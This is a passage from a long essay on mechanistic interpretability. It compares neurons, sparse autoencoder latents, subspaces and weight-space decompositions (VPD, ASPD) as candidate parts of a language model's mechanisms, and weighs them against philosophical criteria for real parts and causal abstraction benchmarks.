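For comparison, a uniform guess over the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8. So some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents make the model confidently wrong.

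But perfect robustness may be the wrong goal. In superposition, inactive operations add a little interference to the output. Suppose 10,000 of them each add either 0.01 or −0.01. Their total is typically about 1 or −1, but an adversary can raise it to about 50 by removing every operation that adds −0.01. Requiring robustness to such removals would make every inactive operation count as important. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same removals for a whole batch of texts when they evaluate a decomposition, so that it can't exploit the interference in a single text. They do not know how much robustness is enough, and suggest considering which removals a researcher would realistically make.

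Superposition raised this same difficulty for localization, and it recurs in the weights. Subcomponents have one advantage over groups of neurons, because removing a subcomponent leaves the neurons in place for other operations. But each neuron combines signals from many subcomponents before applying a nonlinear function, and the team has only preliminary evidence about how complicated these interactions are.

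Redundancy causes the opposite problem to the cancelling pair. Suppose the network uses two components, either of which is enough to produce the right output. VPD can mark one as important and the other as removable, and every permitted removal will leave the output unchanged. The explanation then omits the second component, even though the network uses it.

The fourth requirement, simplicity, is also hard to define, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no principled measure of it. Their subcomponents are rank-one matrices, which are simple in one sense, but some seemed to have two unrelated functions, depending on whether the input was strongly positive or strongly negative. Some of Llama's neurons behave the same way, so dividing up the weights does not automatically remove polysemantic units.

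### Decomposing one task at a time

The model in these experiments is tiny by current standards, and decomposing a much larger one would take a lot of computation. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce the computation by decomposing only what a model uses on a chosen set of inputs. Everything else goes into one large catch-all component per matrix. An adversary can remove any amount of the catch-all on the chosen inputs, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the model's behavior without relying on it. The catch-all stays in place on other text.

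They applied this to the same four-layer model, targeting CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. The method found 1,638 subcomponents with about 7% of the computation needed for the full decomposition. A model made only of these subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but its divergence was 2 or more on every other language tested. On English, it tended to predict "the". Some subcomponents were surprisingly specific, such as one for indentation in CSS but not in Python.

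A stricter test used a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. The model had learned to complete the Python phrases "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey chose two pairs of subcomponents specific to these phrases and swapped the output directions within each pair, rescaling them to match. The model then completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. Training had not optimised for such swaps, and the researchers tried only these two pairs, so they did not pick the best of many attempts.

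This is probably the best evidence so far that a subcomponent's input and output directions describe a connection in the network. But it concerns two short memorised phrases, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect broader knowledge to be harder to edit. Sharkey also helped develop VPD, so this isn't an independent test.

### Tying weights to activations

A test from outside the group was much less favourable. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, compared VPD with their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), on one matrix in Gemma 2 2B. A separate language model, used as a judge, picked the odd text out 20% of the time for VPD's subcomponents, the rate expected from guessing, and 62% of the time for ASPD's. VPD's subcomponents also overlapped far more in the tokens they were active on (0.44, against 0.03 for ASPD's, on a scale from 0 to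 1).

These results show that VPD doesn't automatically work on larger models, but they are weaker evidence that it can't. Cao and colleagues had an interest in their own method's success, and decomposed single matrices, whereas VPD's developers decomposed all of a model's matrices together. Bushnaq and colleagues also report that VPD is sensitive to its training settings, and that too strong a penalty on importance makes the decomposition collapse.

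ASPD pairs each weight component with a feature in the activations, much like an SAE latent, and the component is active only when its feature is. Training requires the features to reconstruct the activations and the active components to reconstruct the output of the chosen weight matrix. The second requirement provides a training signal directly at that matrix, whereas VPD's signal comes from changes in the model's final predictions. Adding the same direct signal to VPD improved its results, though ASPD still did better.

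Cao and colleagues also applied ASPD to the task in which GPT-2 is given text about Mary and John and must predict the name of the person who received the milk. Earlier researchers had identified the attention heads that do this, and ASPD found components in those heads with matching roles. One of these components detects a repeated name and passes a signal to a later head, which helps the model avoid repeating that name.

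But ASPD drops two of the requirements that define VPD. Its components need not add up to the weights, and the unimportant ones need not be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tested adding both requirements and found mixed or negative effects. Without them, the training objective doesn't rule out a lookup table, in which a component could be active on just one kind of input, read that input's direction and write the correct output, whether or not the network treats that input separately. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their formulation. ASPD's components may be easier to interpret than VPD's partly because they have to meet fewer conditions, and interpretability scores can't show whether the network's weights divide that way.

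## Are the parts in the activations or in the weights?

Sparse autoencoders divide up a network's activations, VPD divides up its weights, and ASPD pairs pieces of both. Better scores for one method wouldn't settle which of these pieces are the parts of a mechanism, because that also depends on what counts as a part. Machamer and colleagues define mechanisms in terms of entities and activities, so we can ask which items in a network are entities and which are activities.

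### Entities and activities

Kaiser, in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, lists what each must be like. An entity is a material object, such as a calcium ion in a muscle fibre. It has properties that let it do things, it is wholly present at every moment it exists, and it is fairly stable. An activity is something that entities do, such as releasing calcium ions. It takes time, it actually happens, and it produces change. An entity belongs to a mechanism only if it takes part in an activity at least once while the mechanism runs. An unexercised capacity doesn't belong to it at all, and a stopped watch is not a mechanism. (A number isn't a material object, although the computer memory that holds it is, so applying these terms to a network already stretches them a little.)

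Philosophers disagree about whether activities are a category of their own. Machamer and colleagues think they are. They argue that talk of capacities can't replace talk of activities, because we know that aspirin has the capacity to relieve headaches only because we know that it relieves them. Glennan originally recognised only entities and their properties, and treated an interaction as just a change in one part bringing about a change in another. Kaiser reports Tabery's objection that this leaves "bringing about" unexplained, and that only a specific activity, such as binding or releasing, can explain it. Torres replied that finding the explanation is a job for scientists in the laboratory. Glennan has since accepted activities, though not as a separate category.

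We can inspect a neural network's internal computations directly. If a subcomponent has input direction v and output direction u, it writes (v·h)u when given the activation vector h. We know exactly how a change in h along v changes the amount written along u, and it isn't obvious what a separate category of activity would add. Glennan's original account therefore seems to suit networks rather well. But the distinction between what persists and what happens is useful whether or not activity is a separate category.

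### An open bracket

Suppose v is the direction for "a bracket is open" and u is the direction for "expect a closing bracket", both of length 1. In a text with an open bracket, h has a strength of 3 along v, so the subcomponent writes 3u. In a text without one, the strength is 0 and it writes nothing. Suppose also that another subcomponent reads v and writes w, the direction for "technical text", and that the rest of the layer adds 2 along u in both texts. If all these directions are at right angles, the result of an ablation depends on what the experimenter removes:

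| Removed | Open bracket: strength along u | Open bracket: strength along w | No bracket: strength along u | No bracket: strength along w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| The subcomponent | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| The activation along v | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The activation along u | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the activation along v affects everything that reads it, so the signal for technical text is lost too. Removing the activation along u also removes what the rest of the layer wrote there, even in text without a bracket. Removing the subcomponent breaks only the link between the open bracket and the expected closing one.

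In a real model, this work takes many steps. Bushnaq and colleagues gave their four-layer model a text with an opening angle bracket followed by a list of two letters, and the model gave a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Some subcomponents respond to the opening bracket, attention carries the information forward to the last letter, and MLP subcomponents there raise the score of the closing bracket. When they removed one attention layer's output subcomponents at the last letter, the probability fell to 0.02, while that of a closing round bracket rose from 0.079 to 0.279. The model still predicted a closing bracket, but no longer an angle bracket in particular.

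Two MLP subcomponents contribute most to the final score. Removing one lowered the probability from 0.547 to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. In the dispute about activities, the paper *Mechanisms* argues that activities become problematic when several causes contribute to the same property at the same time, as these two subcomponents do. This happens constantly in a network, because everything that writes to the residual stream adds to the same sum.

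The two drops in probability, 0.389 and 0.304, add up to more than the model's original probability for a closing angle bracket, so they can't be the subcomponents' separate shares of it. The contributions are clearer when measured in odds. Removing one subcomponent divides the odds of the bracket by 6.4, and removing the other divides them by 3.8. If these effects were independent, removing both would divide the odds by about 24, and the measured figure is 25. So at least in this case, each subcomponent makes a definite contribution even though both act on the same number.

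### Activation features as the entities

One answer is that activation features are the entities and the weights connect them. In the example, the entities are "a bracket is open", at strength 3, and "expect a closing bracket", at strength 5. Williams and colleagues call it a core working assumption of the field that features are a network's fundamental components. These vehicles of representation interact with one another and eventually produce the output, as the parts of a mechanism should. The weights are the same for both texts, so only the activation features can explain why the model expects a closing bracket more strongly in one.

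An activation lasts for only one forward pass, a single run from input to output, but I don't think that alone disqualifies it as a part of the network's mechanisms.

The mechanism behind a prediction lasts only as long as that prediction, and whatever a subcomponent writes to the residual stream stays there for later layers to read. Activations can even keep their effect when moved to a different text, as Feucht and colleagues found when they moved them between sums and questions about months.

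Text without a bracket is a harder case. The strength along v is 0 there, so the entity has either vanished or still exists with a strength of zero. If it still exists, it can only be the direction itself. Activation space contains infinitely many directions, and v differs from the rest because some weights write along it and others read from it, so its persistence depends on those weights persisting. Kaiser also groups states with processes and events, as things that occur. "Being at strength 3" is a state of the layer of units, which exists whichever features are active.

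The weights are also hard to classify on this view. A subcomponent looks like an activity because it describes a transformation. But an activity has to actually happen, and the subcomponent still exists when the network processes the text without a bracket, where it transforms nothing. Strictly speaking, the activity is the reading and writing that occurs on a particular input, and the subcomponent makes it possible.

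### Weight components as the entities

This suggests that the weight components are the entities and the activations are their temporary states. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give several reasons to look for mechanisms among the weights. Training works by changing the weights, so whatever the network has learned must be there. The space of all weights contains the whole network and a zero vector that does nothing, so it can also contain vectors that do part of what the network does. A single vector in this space can span many neurons, attention heads and layers. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers, Braun and colleagues would still count those weights as one component. Removing that component should change the output only when the network uses the fact.

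Braun and colleagues also use weight components to define a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. By this definition, "cat or car" is a feature only if the network has a mechanism specifically for that combination. The definition might also explain why the Einstein latent points in a similar direction to physics latents. Braun and colleagues suggest that the network applies the same physics-related mechanisms to all of them. This is still a conjecture, since their experiments used only toy models.

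In the bracket example, the subcomponent persists through both texts and an open bracket activates it. Machamer and colleagues describe a sodium channel in a nerve cell similarly. The channel has a positively charged coil that turns when the voltage across the cell membrane changes, which opens a pore and lets sodium ions in. They insist that the channel's structure is part of the mechanism and not an input to it, even though the structure exists before the mechanism starts. The weights resemble the channel in this respect. The activation is more like the voltage than the ions, because it is a changing quantity and not an object that moves.

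Weights do nothing without inputs, just as the channel does nothing without a change in voltage. A stored file of weights is therefore not a running mechanism, but this doesn't rule out weights as entities in one. The bracket subcomponent does nothing in the text without a bracket, so by Kaiser's standard it doesn't belong to the mechanism behind that prediction. It is still part of the network, just as a cell has many parts that play no role in a particular mechanism.

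It is less clear that the weights are what *acts*. Kaiser thinks every activity needs at least one entity with an active role, such as the ATP molecule that binds to a calcium pump. But v·h equals h·v, so the weights and the activation play the same role in the arithmetic. Which one we call the cause depends on what we compare. The activation makes the difference between the two texts, but if we run the same text through the model before and after training, the weights make at least part of the difference.

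The weights alone are also not the whole mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a network's computation as carried out by its parameters and nonlinearities. A list of weight components leaves out the neurons, which supply the nonlinearities.

### A component together with what it reads and writes

Cao and colleagues describe a component by the direction v it reads, the direction u it writes, and a gate g that specifies when it is active. On this view, a part is a weight component while it is active, which is close to what some philosophers call a "working entity". So in the text with a bracket, the bracket subcomponent is part of the mechanism because it reads 3 and writes 3u.

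The best argument for including the activations is that the weights alone don't determine the parts. For example, the 2×2 identity matrix is the sum of one subcomponent that reads and writes (1, 0) and another that reads and writes (0, 1), but it can also be divided in the same way using (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. If every input lies along one of the axes, only one subcomponent of the first division matters at a time. The second division has this advantage when every input lies along one of the diagonals. The weights are identical in both cases, so only the activations can provide a reason to prefer one division.

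Even for a single subcomponent, the weights alone don't show what it responds to. The matrix uvᵀ equals (−u)(−v)ᵀ, so we can't tell from the weights whether the bracket subcomponent normally works with positive or negative readings. Bushnaq and colleagues had to account for this when they edited the emoticon subcomponent. Its readings were negative on emoticons, so to make the model predict "o", they had to point the new output direction away from "o" so that the two minus signs cancelled.

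Looking at what components read and write also shows how they connect. In GPT-2, Cao and colleagues found a component that is active on names such as NBC, ABC and Fox and reads features for news organisations. It interacts strongly with a component in the next matrix that writes to features about news more generally. They score such interactions by multiplying two factors. One is the dot product of what the earlier component writes and what the later one reads, which depends only on the weights. The other is how strongly the earlier component contributes when the later one is active, averaged over many texts. Two well-aligned components therefore don't interact if they are never active together.

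Cao and colleagues also tested whether removing components affects the intended features. They trained a separate SAE on a matrix's output, found the components that seemed to affect a chosen latent most, and deleted them from the weights. In the language model Qwen-3-8B, deleting ASPD's components produced a change 6.7 times as concentrated on the chosen latent as deleting random components did. For VPD's components the ratio was 0.9, slightly worse than random. The test measures success by changes in SAE latents, so it assumes that latents are the right things to change, which favours a method that ties weights to activation features.

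The gate is the weakest part of this view. The network computes v·h but not the gate g, which in both ASPD and VPD comes from the researchers' own model. A subcomponent can also have no effect because of the network itself, for example when the activation is orthogonal to v or when a later ReLU neuron stays at zero. In such cases, it is a fact about the network that the input doesn't use these weights. But when a subcomponent has a small effect, whether it counts as used depends on how much error the researchers accept.

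The gate does allow a more precise ablation. Setting g to zero at one position removes 3u there and leaves the weights in place everywhere else. In the table, this would give the same numbers as removing the subcomponent, but it prevents only one instance of an activity, while deleting the weights removes the entity and so prevents every later instance too.

Two different sets of weights can compute the same function. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weights leaves the network's output unchanged. This isn't a problem, because a mechanism doesn't have to be one particular list of numbers. Machamer and colleagues distinguish a particular mechanism from a schema, an abstract description that many mechanisms can fit. Two networks with different weights can fit the same schema, just as two nerve cells with different channels can.

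The objection applies to activations too. If we rotate the residual stream by a matrix R and adjust the weights to match, h becomes Rh and v becomes Rv, so every number in both may change. But (Rv)·(Rh) = v·h, so the bracket subcomponent still gives 3 in one text and 0 in the other. The relation between the weights and the activation stays the same, which favours describing them together. This argument doesn't cover every way of rearranging a network. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that their method can score a computation as more complex when it spreads over several layers than when it fits into one, even if the two versions do essentially the same thing.

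## What would show that a candidate part is real?

We can list what a component reads and writes however we divide up a network's weights, even if the division has nothing to do with how the network works. So such a list can't show that the component is part of the network's mechanisms. Philosophers have faced the same problem with brain regions, electrons and beliefs, and have proposed several signs that a part is real. Researchers can test for each of these experimentally in a network, but each test can give false positives.

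### Mutual manipulability

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver asked when a component is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon, meaning that it belongs to the mechanism and does not merely correlate with the phenomenon. Under his criterion, mutual manipulability, the component must be part of the system, changing the component must change the phenomenon, and changing the phenomenon must change the component. For example, damage to a rat's hippocampus impairs its navigation, and putting the rat in a maze changes the activity of its hippocampus. In a network, the equivalent is to ablate a candidate and see whether the behaviour changes, then prompt the behaviour and see whether the candidate's activation changes.

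Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected in 2016 that nobody can intervene on the phenomenon alone. The phenomenon consists of its parts at work, so any intervention that changes it also changes some of the parts at the same time. They call such an intervention "fat-handed". The change in the parts is then not an effect of the change in the phenomenon. In a language model, for example, an experimenter can only change the text, which changes the activations, which change the output, because there is no separate control for "closing a quotation".

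In a revised account published in 2021, Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich define a relevant component as one that lies causally between the mechanism's input and its output. To show this, researchers need matched experiments, one in which changing the input changes the component, and another in which making the same change directly to the component changes the output.

Suppose a network has the output

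y = a − ReLU(4 − z), with z = 5 + b,

where b is always 0 or 1. Changing b changes z, and setting z to zero lowers the output by 4, so z seems to pass both halves of the original test. But z is only ever 5 or 6, the ReLU is zero in both cases, and the output equals a whatever b is. The matched version avoids this false positive, because replacing a z of 5 with a z of 6 has no effect. This is a good reason to patch in values from other inputs instead of setting activations to zero.

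Experiments on brains can produce similar false positives. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region immediately disrupted singing, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recovered their song. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits that could eventually function without the region. Matching doesn't solve every problem either, since a patch can still work by activating a dormant pathway, as in the dispute over subspace patching.

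### Independent detection

William Wimsatt argued in 1981 that we have good reason to think something is real if we can detect it in several independent ways. Suppose each of three methods wrongly reports a part 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they always make the same errors, all three will be wrong 20% of the time, and the two extra methods add nothing. Wimsatt warned that seemingly independent methods often share an assumption.

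The 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B do well on this test, because both Feucht's tracing and Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders found them. Training a transcoder does not require knowing which neurons do addition, so the agreement is some evidence that these neurons are a real part of the mechanism.

Training a second SAE with a different random seed is a much weaker test. Both dictionaries come from the same activations and favour sparsity in the same way, so they can share an artefact. This probably explains the almost inactive direction that the replication of Bricken and colleagues' study found with two seeds. Methods can also agree because they all miss the same thing. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up all suggest that they are the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference.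 Similarly, any number of SAEs could all split a circle into many latents.

### Using a part as a tool

In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Ian Hacking explained that he came to believe in electrons because of how experimenters used them. Physicists looking for free quarks changed the electric charge on a small niobium ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons. Hacking's point was that the physicists understood electrons well enough to use them to study something else, and were no longer testing the electrons themselves.

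By this standard, steering a model along a "bridge" direction to make it talk about bridges is only a start. Feucht and colleagues give a better example. They used the activations that carried a sum to learn something else about the model, which is that it had not yet turned the sum into a month.

A candidate part can also be a useful tool without being the right part. In the earlier example of two units with the values a + b and a − b, raising the first unit by 2 raises both brightness and size by 1. A researcher who raises this unit and measures only brightness will see brightness rise every time. SAEs with random parts probably do well at targeted edits for a similar reason, since a direction needs only some overlap with the right one to be useful.

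A tool may also fail outside the conditions in which researchers tested it. Joshi and colleagues mention circuits whose ablation suppresses a behaviour on the test prompts but which are unreliable on other kinds of text. They also cite cases where a classifier accurately detects a property from a direction, but steering along that direction doesn't reliably change the model's behaviour.

### Compression that supports prediction

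Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) uses the Game of Life as an example, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a simple rule. Some groups of five cells, called gliders, keep returning to the same shape, one cell further along a diagonal. Someone who tracks the gliders can predict the grid with much less work than someone who calculates every cell. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list, and a useful description may contain errors.

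We can estimate how much an SAE compresses activations. Suppose an activation vector has 768 coordinates, and we store each with 8 bits, for a total of 6,144. An SAE with 16,384 latents, of which 32 are active, needs about 330 bits to say which ones they are and 256 to give their strengths. That is less than a tenth of the original. But the decoder directions take up about 100 million bits, so the SAE saves space only after roughly 18,000 activation vectors. (This ignores the reconstruction error, which makes the comparison somewhat generous to the SAE.)

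However, a short description isn't necessarily an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file compresses data but doesn't generally make it easier to understand. The description also has to predict what the network will do on new inputs and under interventions. The transcoder with latents for "a without b" and "b without a" fails this test because its sparser code matches the network only on the training inputs. Compressing the wrong thing can also produce false positives, as when the patterns an SAE finds in an untrained network come only from the text.

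### Why a part need not be interpretable

A part can have all of these marks even if no one can say what it means. Dennett made this point about patterns, which he considered real whether or not anyone finds the short description of them.

A clear label is neither sufficient nor necessary to show that a candidate part is real. Automated descriptions score well even on latents from untrained networks. Joshi and colleagues also suggest that a model may contain structure that people have no words for, so researchers would have to invent them. For example, Llama adds partly by using "position on a circle of period 5", which is hardly an everyday concept, and nobody would have thought of it from looking at a few texts.

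Researchers want parts they can understand, because an explanation nobody can follow is of little use. But if they search only for parts with familiar labels, they will tend to find such parts whether or not the network depends on them.

### Causal abstraction

A part can pass all of these tests while its function remains unknown. Causal abstraction compares the network with a proposed algorithm, whose variables are the steps of the calculation. A part realises a variable if swapping the part's state between two inputs has the same effect on the network's output as swapping the variable has on the algorithm's output. Distributed alignment search (DAS) searches for subspaces that meet this standard.

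*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses addition with carrying as an example. To add 17 and 25, the algorithm adds 7 and 5, carries a 1, and gets 42. Adding 30 and 47 requires no carry. If we run the algorithm on 17 + 25 but take the carry from 30 + 47, the tens digit is 1 + 2 + 0 and the answer is 32. So if some subspace of a language model's activations represents the carry, copying its contents from a run on 30 + 47 into a run on 17 + 25 should make the model answer 32.

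This is a matched experiment with a more precise prediction, because the output has to change to a particular wrong answer. It also bears on whether the part represents anything. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, a 2025 philosophical analysis of the method, adopts three conditions for representation: an internal state must carry information about a property, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. After the swap, the subspace encodes "no carry" when there should be a carry, and the model makes the corresponding mistake.

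The swaps rarely match the algorithm on every pair of inputs, and it is then unclear whether the network sometimes misrepresents the carry or runs a slightly different algorithm. Adding exceptions to the algorithm can always improve the fit. The same analysis suggests that the simpler algorithm might still explain more, for instance if the wider system tends to correct the exceptions as errors.

### Any algorithm in any network

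In DAS, the researcher may rotate the activation space before making the swap. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit the translation to rotations, and more flexible translations cause a serious problem.

Suppose a network has two hidden units that hold its inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 if the first unit is above 0.5. It simply copies a and ignores b. Someone proposes that it really uses a more roundabout algorithm, which first computes V, whether a and b differ, and then works out a from V and b. We can translate each activation vector into these terms:

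| Hidden units (a, b) | V | b | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

To change V from 1 to 0 in the second row while keeping b at 0, we translate the new values back into hidden units, which gives (0, 0). The output becomes 0, as the roundabout algorithm predicts. Every other swap works too, so the algorithm passes the test, even though no step in the network computes or uses V.

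A patch along a fixed direction can't do this. Swapping V from (0, 1) into (0, 0) would have to raise the first unit above 0.5, and swapping it from (1, 1) into (1, 0) would have to lower the first unit to 0.5 or below. But the two vectors differ by (0, 1) in both cases, so the patch adds the same amount to the first unit.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the translation can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The proof relies on four fairly mild assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Every layer must give different inputs different activations, so that the translation can map them to different values. For every possible output, each layer must have some activation that produces it. The network must also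 be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments on language models with random weights, using small reversible networks as translations. Swaps reached 100% accuracy on a task like the one about Mary and John, although an untrained model can't do the task. The translation had learned to find whatever activation would make the model output the right name, so the accuracy came from the translation.

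The philosophical analysis of causal abstraction treats Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a new version of an old argument. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, almost any object implements almost any program. Many philosophers expected that adding causal requirements would block the argument, but the theorem gives a trivial result even when those requirements are met.

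### Which translations should count?

The obvious restriction is to allow only linear translations. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of linear translations rose roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer translation was nearly perfect from the start of training. Sutter and colleagues say this makes linear representation more plausible to them, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. Linear translations also sometimes scored higher than the model itself on the task, so even they may add something that isn't in the model.

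Linear translations can be justified partly because a later weight matrix can undo a rotation in one step, so the network can read a rotated variable as easily as an unrotated one. By contrast, an eight-layer translation may perform a calculation that the model never does. But this doesn't justify allowing only linear translations, because a later MLP block can read a nonlinear combination. Csordás and colleagues found small recurrent networks that store a symbol's position in a sequence in the length of a vector, which no rotation can isolate. According to the philosophical analysis, nobody had found a comparable case in a pretrained large language model by 2025.

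Another restriction is that the translation must work on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues tested a translation on names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low. A translation that captured how the model keeps track of names would presumably have worked on the new ones too. This test is easy to apply and excludes translations that only memorise. In their other experiments, however, the learned translations did generalise to unseen examples of the same kind. Trying the same kind of translation on an untrained copy of the network would also help. If it succeeds there, its success on the trained network is little evidence that the candidate part is real.

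None of these restrictions follows from the idea that explaining a system means being able to control it. In the table above, the translation gives us complete control over V. Anyone who denies that V is part of the network has to require more than control, most naturally that the network itself reads V somewhere. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's distinction between matching a model's outputs and matching its internal steps suggests a similar requirement.

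### Comparing candidates on the same tasks

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues compares several kinds of candidate part by the accuracy of swaps. Its tasks include multiple-choice questions, two-digit addition, and questions about a city's country, continent and language. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B as percentages, averaged over layers. A training procedure selected which coordinates and SAE latents to swap. The last column gives the better of two methods that one team submitted later in 2025.

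| Variable | Whole vector | Coordinates | SAE latents | Subspace (DAS) | Later entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position of the answer, science questions | 47 | 69 | 55 | 74 | – |
| Position of the answer, simple questions | 46 | 66 | 58 | 77 | 81 |
| Carry in addition | 35 | 47 | 38 | 54 | 53 |
| Continent of a city | 53 | 68 | 64 | 75 | 84 |
| Country of a city | 47 | 53 | 50 | 58 | 70 |
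| Language of a city | 47 | 58 | 55 | 63 | 72 |

Subspaces found by DAS did best among the original methods, but DAS is also the only one of these that learns its directions from the variable it will be tested on. Surprisingly, SAE latents did worse than plain coordinates in every row. The benchmark calls these coordinates "neurons", but in the tasks shown here they are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. The results therefore show that the latents of publicly available SAEs were no better for isolating these variables than a well-chosen set of more or less arbitrary axes, but not that neurons in the strict sense are better parts than SAE latents. The score also doesn't account for the number of coordinates in the set, so a large set may score well even if it would make a poor part.

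The best score at any single layer can also be misleading. Swapping the whole vector transferred the answer to the science questions with 100% accuracy at its best layer, because the vector contains all the model's information at that point. Average scores and scores on more specific variables better indicate whether a method has isolated anything.

The low scores for the carry could mean that the methods failed to find it, or that no such variable exists. Feucht and colleagues' number circles make the second explanation quite plausible for Llama. A benchmark of this kind can only test candidates against algorithms that somebody has proposed.

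Both later entries extend DAS with nonlinear functions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that these entries scored 8 to 12 points higher than DAS on the questions about cities. The simpler method, which adds only one fixed nonlinear function, did about as well there as the one that also adds an MLP during training. Arad and colleagues cite the theorem by Sutter's team and warn that such flexible methods may find variables that the model doesn't have. Without a comparison on untrained models, it is hard to know how much of the gain comes from finding better parts.

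### How the four candidates compare

The benchmark doesn't test weight components at all, so a comparison of all four candidates has to rely on separate studies.

| Test | Neurons | SAE directions | Subspaces | Weight components |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causally between input and output | Good for some, such as Llama's addition neurons, but many also affect unrelated behaviour | Good for a few latents, such as the one for Arabic script, and unknown for most | Good for the weekday plane, though a patch can activate a dormant pathway | Good for some in small models, though removability in any combination holds only approximately |
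| Independent detection | Good in later layers, where transcoders relearn many neurons | Mixed, because many latents change with the seed and the methods share assumptions | Fairly good for the weekday plane, which both SAEs and direct fitting can locate | Weak so far, because the components vary with the seed |
| Use as a tool | Limited, because a neuron's role can change on other kinds of text | Mixed, because SAEs with random parts edit as well | Good for grammatical roles, where edits change who the model takes to be clever | Promising, but the best case involves two short Python phrases |
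| Compression that supports prediction | Mixed, because circuits are small but have very many connections | Good for activations, less clear for the computation | Good where one rule covers many values, including unseen ones | Unsettled, because even one prediction took 150 subcomponents |

Subspaces rate slightly higher, partly because researchers have mostly tested them on variables they already had reason to expect. The ratings vary more within each column than between columns. Llama's addition neurons pass more of the tests than most SAE latents, while a neuron that responds to lipstick and wild boars would pass few. The evidence for the addition neurons comes partly from the number circles they write to, so it supports both a group of neurons and a set of subspaces.

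## Is there one correct decomposition?

Llama's addition neurons and the subspaces they write to can both be parts of one mechanism, so they don't compete. But many proposed decompositions do, and it is not obvious that only one of them can be right.

Realists about decomposition think that a network has its own divisions, which researchers can find or miss. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey and colleagues (2025) ask how best to carve a network "at its joints". They suggest looking for the joints in theories of why networks generalise to new inputs, but say that no such theory has yet produced anything interpretability researchers can easily use. The traditional philosophical version of realism is stronger. Franklin-Hall (2015) explains in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks* that, on this view, whether a classification follows the world's joints does not depend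 on human languages or concepts. Bushnaq and colleagues also write of "ground truth" mechanisms, but add in a footnote that this requires accepting that networks larger than toy models have them.

Williams and colleagues reject what they call the assumption of the One True Decomposition. They point out that mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms. A neuron's firing can be a single step in one account of the brain and be explained by ion channels in another, and neither account is more mechanistic. They conclude that researchers should judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. The best decomposition may then depend on whether the goal is to control a model's outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception.

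### Levels and rivals

Several accounts of a network can all be true when they describe nested mechanisms. That doesn't mean different ways of dividing the network at the same level can all be true, as the small network from the discussion of transcoders shows. Its neurons, N = ReLU(a + b) and M = ReLU(a + b − 1), combine as N − 2M to detect when exactly one of the inputs a and b is 1.

We can describe this network at three levels. As a whole, it detects whether its inputs differ. One level down, N counts the active inputs, M detects whether both are active, and the output combines them. At the lowest level, each neuron adds some numbers and turns negative totals into zero. All three accounts are true, and each lower one adds detail to the one above it.

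The transcoder's latents suggest a rival account, in which the network detects "a without b" and "b without a", then adds the results:

| Inputs (a, b) | N | M | a without b | b without a | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This rival account is at the same level as the one about N and M and gives the right output for every input, but it is false of this network. Under this account, running the network on (1, 0) with the value of "a without b" taken from a run on (0, 1) should change the output from 1 to 0. However, the neurons have the same values in both runs, so no patch from one run to the other can change anything.

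Williams and colleagues can accept this result, because the rival fails their own standard on intervention. But their argument from levels doesn't justify tolerating rivals that divide a network differently at the same level. It also addresses only some of the problems with learned dictionaries. When a larger dictionary splits a latent into more specific ones, the coarse and fine descriptions may both be true. But two dictionaries of the same size can have different latents because of their random seeds, and then neither set is a more detailed version of the other.

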